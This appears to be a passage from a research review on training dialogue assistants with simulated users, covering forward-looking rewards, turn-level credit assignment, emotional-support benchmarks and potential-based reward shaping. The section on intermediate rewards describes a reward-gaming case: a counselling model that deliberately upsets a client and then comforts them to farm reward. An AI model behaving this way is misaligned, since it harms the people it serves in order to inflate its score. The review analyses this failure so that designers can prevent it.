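| Email | She says the manager has left, and the assistant rewrites it | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Email | She accepts it as it is | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
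| Email | She explains at length, and the assistant rewrites it | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.40 |
| Question | She says the manager has left and names the successor | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 1.20 |
| Question | She says the manager has left | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 1.10 |
| Question | She says, "Just write it" | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.55 |

The email's value is (0.55 + 0.25 + 0.40)/3 = 0.40, and the question's is (1.20 + 1.10 + 0.55)/3 = 0.95. The question has the higher value because of what follows it, even though its immediate grade is lower.

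Wu and colleagues describe a similar case from their coding task. A user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplied code that also removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other asked about the user's requirements. A judge of immediate helpfulness rated the code higher. Both replies scored zero on a test of immediate success, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored much higher than the code when the evaluation looked two or three exchanges ahead.

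During training, the assistant drafts several replies at each turn and ranks them by V. The best one becomes an example to imitate, and the conversation continues from it. Pairs of better and worse replies are used for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse one. In a later "online" stage, the model being trained takes part in the simulations, so the values reflect what it would do with an answer. Once trained, the model replies without running simulations.

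### Results in simulation and with people

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on three tasks: recreating magazine-style articles, writing code and solving hard maths problems. They compared it with the untrained model, both with and without a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user.

| Assistant | Articles (overlap with the original, BLEU) | Code (tests passed) | Maths (correct) |
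|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Prompted to ask | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| CollabLLM (online DPO) | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

The average improvement over the prompted model is 18.5%, but the scores were low to begin with. In maths, the 4-point gain is eight more correct answers out of 200. Conversations also became shorter on all three tasks.

A comparison of rewards on the article task gives better evidence that looking ahead matters. Rewards based on the next one to three exchanges generally did better than rewards based on the immediate reply, including one that already counted cost and engagement.

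The judge's scores for interactivity rose much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100 on articles. But the judge's instructions reserve the top mark for an assistant that "asks all relevant questions", and engagement was also part of the training reward, so a question can earn credit just for being asked. In the email example, engagement accounts for 0.30 of the question's 0.55 lead.

In a user study, 201 people each wrote a document with one of the three assistants. Compared with those who used the untrained model, people who used CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time. They rated 57% of their documents "very good", against 39% for the untrained model. However, participants had written notes beforehand and were instructed not to paste them all at once and to make an effort to answer the assistant's questions. These instructions favour an assistant that asks questions. Someone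 who pastes all their notes into the first message has less to gain from being asked.

### Later tests of the idea

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, followed the same study protocol with 283 people, who compared two assistants' replies side by side. The researchers trained small assistants that differed only in the simulated user they were trained with. For one, the simulated user was a language model told to play a user, as in CollabLLM. People preferred this assistant to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. For another, the simulated user was a model fine-tuned on real users' messages, and people preferred that assistant to the untrained one 58.1% of the time.

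The judges scored the first assistant 88.5 out of 100 with its own simulated user, up from 68.5 before training, but only 72.9 with the fine-tuned one. The second assistant scored 88.7 and 82.5 with the same two users. Suh and colleagues rewarded whole conversations rather than simulating separate futures for each reply, and they used different models, so their study isn't a direct replication of CollabLLM. But it shows that large gains with a role-playing simulator can disappear with people.

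Results for CollabLLM vary. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) lists it as a baseline on the same tasks, with 16.2% in maths, close to the original result, but only 10.2% in code and 28.0 on articles. Models without special training still rarely ask questions. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested seven of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on real requests from which they had removed the user's aim and sometimes some details too. Every model asked a question in fewer than 11% of cases.

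### What a simulated user should hold back

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as

(expected result of acting on the answer) − (expected result of acting now),

where the assistant makes the best choice it can in each case. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that the woman's manager still works there. An email to the right person is worth 1 and an email to the wrong person 0. Acting now is worth 0.6, and acting after an answer is worth 1, so the question is worth 0.4.

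If the simulated woman, like many synthetic counselling clients, tells everything in her first message, including that the manager has left, acting now is also worth 1. The question then adds nothing, and its value is negative once the effort of reading and answering it is subtracted. The same happens if she reveals the manager's departure in her next message whatever the assistant says, except that an assistant that didn't ask has wasted a draft. An assistant trained with such users would learn that asking has no benefit.

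A useful simulated user must therefore be given the whole goal but reveal it gradually. Wu and colleagues instructed their simulated user to start with vague or incomplete demands and provide details when asked. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) sets a separate rule for each task. In maths, the user has the correct answer and may point out a wrong step, but never hints at the answer. In coding, the user answers the question asked without pasting the full specification. In writing tasks, the user gives only the minimum information needed.

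Language models follow such rules imperfectly. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, gives the simulator none of the user's preferences, because leaking them would make the tasks much easier. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* that a simulator rewarded for conveying all its requirements can put them all in the first message. They gave theirs only an abstract version of the task and also rewarded it for fooling a classifier trained to recognise real users. Its conversations passed at least one of three naturalness tests 71.8% of the time, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5.6-Sol prompted to play a user.

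A simulated user that withholds too much causes the opposite error. In the tests by Zhang, Bao and colleagues, the user reveals a missing detail only when the assistant asks a matching question, and the conversation ends as soon as the assistant gives an answer, so the user can never correct it by saying, "No, she left last month." Real people often correct a bad draft, so guessing first does less harm with them than these tests suggest.

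Real users may also not know what they want yet, or may give incomplete answers. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) addresses the first problem with simulated users who have internal cognitive states. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the second by randomly deleting sentences from a simulated customer's replies. Deleting about 40% of the sentences cut one trained agent's success by 12.7 percentage points. Training with such customers didn't reliably help the usual method.

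### Too many simulations and too many questions

Simulating three continuations of two exchanges each takes up to 12 messages per candidate reply, plus the judging. Comparing just two replies at each of the 2,303 turns in CollabLLM's article training data would take about 55,000 messages. Averages over three continuations are still noisy. If the scores of continuations have a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.24, so a reply that is better by 0.1 will often score lower.

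Zhang, Bao and colleagues reduce the work involved by building a map of possible conversations before training starts. Each point on the map represents the facts the assistant has learned so far. A question earns credit for the facts it reveals immediately and for the average result of the paths that follow. Without credit for the later paths, the final answers covered the user's needs less well, with F1 falling from 0.64 to 0.58 on requests that lacked a clear aim.

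Rewarding later results can still produce too many questions. On a reading task that CollabLLM hadn't trained on, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. One participant in the user study complained that it had asked for information they had already given. The token penalty may be too weak to prevent this. At λ = 0.0005, a question and answer totalling 60 tokens lowers the reward by 0.03, which a 0.1 increase in the engagement score would more than offset.

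The alternatives show that a model can learn not to ask unnecessary questions. The map-based method asked on 88% of the requests that lacked a clear aim but only 5% of complete ones, while the same model, when prompted to ask, did so on 43% of complete requests. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) found that some models resolved a fair share of ambiguous requests but scored badly once their questions and penalties were counted against them.

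An assistant that asks better questions can also need fewer of them. Pranav M R and colleagues trained an assistant to recover details missing from image descriptions, using simulated users who answered only what it asked. In a study with 76 people and 456 rounds, participants answered an average of 2.81 questions per round with the trained assistant and 4.90 with the untrained one. With the trained assistant, they got images closer to the target and finished sooner, although its questions were about 21 words longer and the whole exchange contained more text.

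### The right moment rather than the right order

These methods reward a question for its consequences at a particular point in the conversation. Asking about the manager is valuable before the assistant writes the email, less valuable after a draft, and nearly worthless once the woman has sent it. A model can therefore learn to ask before advising without an explicit rule. In the experiment with deleted sentences, a prompt that made agents ask five times as often after a loss barely changed their success. When the researchers replayed conversations from the point of a loss, a single request at the right moment recovered far more than asking after every loss.

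But these methods don't reward the order itself. If two questions reveal the same facts in either order, the map-based method merges the two paths and gives both the same future value. Likewise, an assistant that advises first, learns from the user's objection and then advises well can score as highly as one that asks first, if the final result, cost and engagement score are the same.

This matters if people benefit from being asked questions, regardless of what the helper learns. Feng suggested they do when she argued that questions let people show what they know. Comparing an article with a reference text can't measure that benefit. To measure it, a simulated user would have to react to questions as a real person would, and the score would have to count that reaction. Counselling also has no reference answer, and two further exchanges are rarely enough to find out whether someone acted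 on the advice.

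## Dividing a conversation's reward among its turns

Simulating several futures for each candidate reply takes a lot of computation. An approach that needs less is to let the model finish a few whole conversations, then estimate how much each turn contributed to the result.

A model chooses each reply using its *policy*, which assigns a probability to every possible reply given the conversation so far. An *advantage* is how much better a reply did than a baseline, usually the average of several attempts. Training makes replies with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. A *dialogue-level advantage* is one number shared by every turn of a conversation, while a *turn-level advantage* applies to a single turn.

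### One example with three training signals

Suppose a model practises on a simulated version of the woman who missed a promotion, and the reward for each reply is how much better she says she feels after it. In one attempt, the model reflects, asks, then advises, and earns 0.1, 0 and 0.7. In another, it advises, asks, then reflects, and earns 0.3, 0 and 0.1. The advice earns less in the second attempt because the model gives it before learning anything about her situation.

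The table shows three ways to turn these invented rewards into advantages.

| Reply | Reward | Return | Advantage from shared score | Advantage from immediate reward | Advantage from return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflect | 0.1 | 0.8 | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Ask | 0 | 0.7 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Advise | 0.7 | 0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Advise | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Ask | 0 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
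| Reflect | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

With a shared score, the training program subtracts the average total, 0.6, from each conversation's total, 0.8 and 0.4. Every reply in the better conversation gets +0.2 and every reply in the weaker one gets −0.2, so the closing reflection gets the same penalty as the premature advice.

With immediate rewards, the program subtracts the average of all six rewards, 0.2, from each one. Opening with advice gets +0.1 and opening with a reflection gets −0.1, so the model learns to advise first.

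With returns, each reply also gets credit for everything that follows it. The program compares replies at the same turn. The opening reflection has a return of 0.8 and the opening advice has 0.4, so the model learns to reflect first.

### Identical questions with different histories

The two questions have the same wording and receive the same reward, but their advantages from returns are +0.3 and −0.3. The program compares them only because both came second, even though one follows a reflection and comes before the advice, while the other follows advice that the woman has already answered with "maybe". The gap of 0.6 between their returns comes entirely from the replies after them, so it is weak evidence of whether asking was a good choice at either point.

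The opening replies are easier to compare because both answer the same message. To compare second turns fairly, the program would have to return to the point just after the reflection and try asking, advising and reflecting again from there. Repeating this along every branch soon becomes impossible, because four possible replies at each of 15 turns make 4¹⁵ conversations, or more than a billion.

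Another option is a *critic*, a model that learns to predict the return from any point in a conversation. The advantage is then the actual return minus the critic's prediction for that history. A good critic would predict a lower return after the premature advice, so the advice wouldn't reduce the question's advantage. But critics can be wrong, and their errors can build up over long conversations.

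### MICA

In *MICA*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models to give emotional support, using neither a critic nor branching conversations. They adapted EMPA, a test of empathy in long conversations. The language model Qwen3-235B played the user, directed how the user's feelings developed, and judged every reply.

The user's state consists of three numbers, for the needs to be understood, to be comforted and to be encouraged to act. All three are zero when the needs are met. The distance from that point is

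φ = √(x² + y² + z²),

and the reward for a reply is the distance before it minus the distance after it.

Under this formula, the value of comfort depends on how much the user has already had. Suppose a user starts at (−3, −4, 0), a distance of 5 from the origin. A reply that adds 4 to the second number fully meets the need for comfort and moves the user to (−3, 0, 0). The distance falls to 3, so the reward is 2. If the next reply adds another 1 for comfort, the user moves to (−3, 1, 0), the distance rises to about 3.16, and the reward is about −0.16.

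Zhang and colleagues also tried using the remaining distance itself as the reward. This worked badly because the distance depends mostly on earlier turns. An excellent reply late in a bad conversation still leaves the user farther from zero than a poor reply in a good conversation.

For each scenario, the model being trained held four conversations. MICA computes two advantages for every reply and mixes them:

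A = α(Rₜ − μₜ)/σₜ + (1 − α)(rₜ − μ)/σ.

Rₜ is the return from turn t, with later rewards discounted by 0.95 per turn. μₜ and σₜ are the average and standard deviation of the returns at that turn across the four conversations. rₜ is the immediate reward, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of immediate rewards across all turns of all four conversations. Zhang and colleagues calculate the average and standard deviation separately for each turn only for returns, because returns changed systematically over a conversation and immediate rewards did not. They set α to 0.5, which weights returns and immediate rewards equally.

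The example with the missed promotion has only two conversations, so the normalised returns are +1 at every turn of the better one and −1 at every turn of the weaker one. Mixing in the immediate rewards gives advantages of 0.30, 0.09 and 1.52 for reflect, ask, advise, and −0.30, −0.91 and −0.70 for advise, ask, reflect. The model therefore learns to open with the reflection, and the advice that worked gets most of the credit. But the two questions still get very different advantages because MICA doesn't match the histories, though its comparison by turn number is more stable and takes less computation.

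### What the mixture adds

Zhang and colleagues compared MICA with three simpler ways of using the same rewards. Two of them, the common training method GRPO and one version of REINFORCE++, added up the rewards and gave every turn the same dialogue-level advantage. The third, another version of REINFORCE++, used only each turn's immediate reward. The table shows scores on EMPA's 30 test cases, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as both the user and the judge.

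| Model | Untrained | Shared score (GRPO) | Shared score (REINFORCE++) | Immediate rewards | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 31.7 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 33.6 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 74.2 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

MICA did best with all four models, but immediate rewards alone account for 41% to 70% of its lead over the REINFORCE++ version with a shared score. In the example, the model learned from immediate rewards to advise too early. If such conflicts between early and late rewards were common in these conversations, a model trained on immediate rewards alone should have done worse than it did.

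When Zhang and colleagues tested each half of the mixture alone, Qwen3-8B scored 38.5 with immediate rewards and 36.1 with returns, compared with 41.5 with both. Qwen2.5-7B scored 50.8 with immediate rewards, 54.5 with returns, and 58.2 with both. Using the remaining distance as an immediate reward raised Qwen3-8B's score only from 13.3 to 18.2.

The benefit of mixing may be smaller than these figures suggest. In the same comparison, Qwen2.5-7B passed an average of 6.0 test cases with immediate rewards, 6.7 with returns and 8.7 with both. In a separate experiment with five runs for each value of α, the averages were 8.0, 8.4 and 9.0. Mixing therefore beat returns alone by 2.0 cases in the first experiment and 0.6 in the second.

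The choice of training judge made little difference. Each model's EMPA scores differed by at most 2.7 points across three training judges, and the judges' scores for the same replies pointed in similar directions. But language models played all the users and did all the judging.

### Sales calls, refund disputes and ratings after a chat

*Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) combined rewards for individual turns with a reward for the whole sales call. The sales agent earned the turn reward by keeping replies close to 30 tokens, with a penalty for repetitive or heavily scripted ones. The reward at the end of the call depended on whether the simulated customer agreed to buy and whether the agent broke any sales regulations.

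If a program adds such rewards together before normalising them, the larger can leave the smaller with little effect. For example, if the final rewards vary by about 10 points and the turn rewards by about 0.5, dividing the sum by its overall spread shrinks a typical difference between turns to about 0.05. Yang and colleagues used a separate critic for each kind of reward, normalised the two advantages separately, and then added them.

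The agent made a sale in 24.44% of simulated calls, compared with 22.88% for GRPO. Repetition between turns fell from 15.29% to 2.71%. But an agent trained without the separate normalisation made a sale in 24.13% of calls and repeated itself less, at 1.68%. Training on whole conversations mattered more, since an agent trained only on single turns made a sale in 21.64% of calls.

The simulator is better grounded in real behaviour than most. Across 50 combinations of product category and customer type, its sales predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with results from real calls. This supports using it to predict sales, but not necessarily to decide which reply in a call produced the sale.

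*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a simulated user, but bases the rewards on that user's feelings. After each reply, the simulated user updates two numbers from 0 to 100, one for its negative emotion and one for its relationship with the model. The final numbers determine the score for the whole dialogue. The reward for a turn is the average of the fall in negative emotion and the improvement in the relationship, divided by 100.

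Their training method starts with a shared dialogue-level advantage, then adds

α(rₜ − r̄),

where r̄ is the average turn reward in that conversation. These additions sum to zero, so they move credit between turns without raising or lowering the conversation's total.

In the missed-promotion example, the first reward is 0.17 below average when the model opens with a reflection and 0.17 above average when it opens with advice. With normalised shared advantages of +1 and −1, the reflection scores higher overall if α is below 6. Above 6, the immediate benefit of the advice outweighs the better conversation that follows the reflection. Turn rewards in EIBench differ much less, usually by about 0.01, so Zhu and colleagues could set α to 15, though the average result got worse at 20.

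Training raised Qwen3-8B from −22.4 to +22.4 on a scale from −100 to 100, where 0 means the user's state hasn't improved or worsened overall. The model reached only −4.9 when trained without turn rewards, and +10.0 when trained without subtracting the conversation's average. The full version scored +16.6 with a simulator it hadn't trained on. Human volunteers ranked 15 existing models in much the same order as the training simulator did, but those 15 didn't include the trained models.

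When no simulator reports the user's feelings, the only feedback may be a rating given at the end. In *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) used 1,656 video conversations averaging 31 minutes. Afterwards, each participant rated how positive or negative they had felt overall. Lee and colleagues trained a model to score every utterance so that the scores added up to this rating.

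The total doesn't determine how to split the credit among the turns. A rating of 0.8 could be 0.1 + 0 + 0.7, or 0.7 + 0 + 0.1, or three nearly equal parts. Lee and colleagues therefore also trained the scores to be higher when the listener's face showed a positive emotion. In a comparison of chatbots, raters said they would talk again to the one trained this way in 42% of cases, compared with 28% for the untrained version and 11% for one trained without the faces.

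A follow-up, *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025), asked a language model to divide the rating by giving each important utterance a positive or negative share, with all shares adding up to the rating. In one version, the model also received descriptions of the listener's expressions, gaze and voice. When one speaker asked whether the other had finished college, the model gave the question a clearly negative score with these descriptions and a neutral or slightly positive score with only the words.

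The new scores' totals were closer to the final ratings, with a mean squared error of 24.3 compared with 176.9 for the 2024 method. But this doesn't show that the new scores credited the right turns. In the follow-up's comparison, 21% of raters' judgments favoured talking again to the chatbot trained with the new scores and expressions, and 23% favoured the one trained with the 2024 method. The follow-up warns that small changes in the instructions can greatly change how the language model divides a rating.

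### When intermediate rewards cancel out

Rewarding progress can teach a model to create problems so that it can solve them. If a model acting as a counsellor gains a point whenever a client calms down and loses nothing when the client gets upset, it can gain points indefinitely by upsetting the client and then comforting them. Scoring changes in the client's state in both directions avoids this, because each decline subtracts as many points as the later recovery adds.

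Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general result about such rewards. A designer first assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* give the extra reward for moving from s to s′ as

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Adding F to the existing rewards can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. This is called *potential-based shaping*.

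Without discounting, the potentials in the middle of the conversation cancel. MICA's reward is the fall in distance, so over n turns

(φ₀ − φ₁) + (φ₁ − φ₂) + … + (φₙ₋₁ − φₙ) = φ₀ − φₙ.

The total reward depends only on the starting and final distances. Suppose the distances in one conversation are 10, 9, 9 and 4, and in another they are 10, 5, 5 and 4. In the first, the assistant might reflect, ask and then advise, while in the second it advises first and gets most of the effect immediately. Both conversations earn 6. In the missed-promotion example, the totals differ because the woman ends up feeling better after the first conversation. If the closing reflection in the other conversation had earned 0.5 instead of 0.1, both would have earned 0.8.

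With MICA's discount of 0.95 per turn, the conversation with late progress earns 5.51 and the one with early progress earns 5.90. The formula for F removes this preference for early progress by discounting the new potential as well. Both conversations then earn 10 − 0.95³ × 4, or about 6.57.

The 1999 result also requires every conversation to end at the same potential, usually zero. All conversations that start in the same state then get the same total bonus, so only the ordinary reward affects which is best. Zhang and colleagues have no separate reward for the outcome, so they leave the final distance in the total. Their sum therefore rewards a good ending regardless of how the conversation reached it.

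Adding a potential for asking questions wouldn't fix this. Suppose the potential rises by 1 once the helper has asked something. The helper gains the point whether it asks before or after giving advice, and loses it when the potential returns to zero at the end. To favour asking first even when both orders end equally well, the designer has to reward the order itself. One way is to use a reward machine that subtracts a point if the helper gives advice before asking any question, although the helper may then ask empty questions.

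*Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows that any added reward not based on potentials may change which policy is best, unless the designer knows more about the task. This is usually a reason to avoid such rewards, but a designer who values asking first for its own sake would add one in order to change the best policy.

### Whether training changed the order of moves

None of these papers labels a model's moves before and after training, so none shows that training changed their order. Zhang and colleagues come close by measuring how well each reply fits the user's needs at that moment, on a scale from −1 to 1. Analysing a problem when the user wants comfort, for example, scores below 0. MICA improved this fit for every model, but a model could improve its fit just by offering more comfort throughout.

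They also found that conversations grew from an average of 26.9 turns to 32.3 as they shifted the weight from immediate rewards to returns. This shows that the training signal can change how a conversation develops. A longer conversation gives the model more turns to ask questions before giving advice, but it could use those turns for anything.

The scores in the sample conversation also contain little information about which reply helped most. A user is delighted to have finally learned to parallel park, and the model praises and encourages her in 12 replies without asking a genuine question or giving any advice. The judge gave 11 of those replies a score of 1 for each of the three needs.

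The best hint that training changed the order of moves is an example from EIBench. A customer wants a refund 35 days after buying something, but the limit is 14 days. The untrained model keeps repeating the rule. The trained model first acknowledges the customer's frustration and asks what stopped working, then asks whether a credit would help, and finally offers a credit and promises to log a request for the missing feature. This is the order Feng's model recommends, but it is a single example chosen by the researchers. The trained model also offers things the untrained one never mentions, so the better result may have little to do with order.

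Training in EIBench could teach order if the simulated user's reactions depend on it. In one scenario, the simulated user, Lin, is angry with her friend Sam and wants the model, playing another friend, to take her side. Lin's instructions are to get angrier if the model tries to see Sam's point of view before acknowledging her hurt. Breaking this precedence rule leaves Lin in a worse state, so the ordinary reward for changes in her state can teach the model to follow it. As with the simulated smokers, though, the researchers wrote the required order into the user's instructions.

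Zhu and colleagues measured how the length of replies changed over a conversation. The untrained model's replies grew steadily, from 78 characters at the first turn to 161 at the eighth. After training, replies peaked at 130 characters at the third turn and then became shorter. Training therefore changed how length varied over the conversation, but these figures don't measure which moves the model made at each stage.

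The sales study measured sales, compliance with regulations, repetition and whether customers noticed they were talking to a machine. Its turn reward measures only how many words a reply shares with the previous three turns. In both the study by Lee and colleagues and the 2025 follow-up, raters judged single replies to fixed conversation histories, so the chatbots never had to decide what to do over several turns.

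To test this directly, researchers could have the untrained and trained models talk to the same simulated users, label the models' moves, and check how often a question comes before the first piece of advice. As with BOLT, they would also have to allow for how often each model asks questions and gives advice. If a conversation contains q questions and a pieces of advice in random order, the chance that a question comes first is q/(q + a). That is one half with one question and one piece of advice, but three-quarters with three questions and one piece of advice. Only an increase beyond what this formula predicts would count as a change in order.
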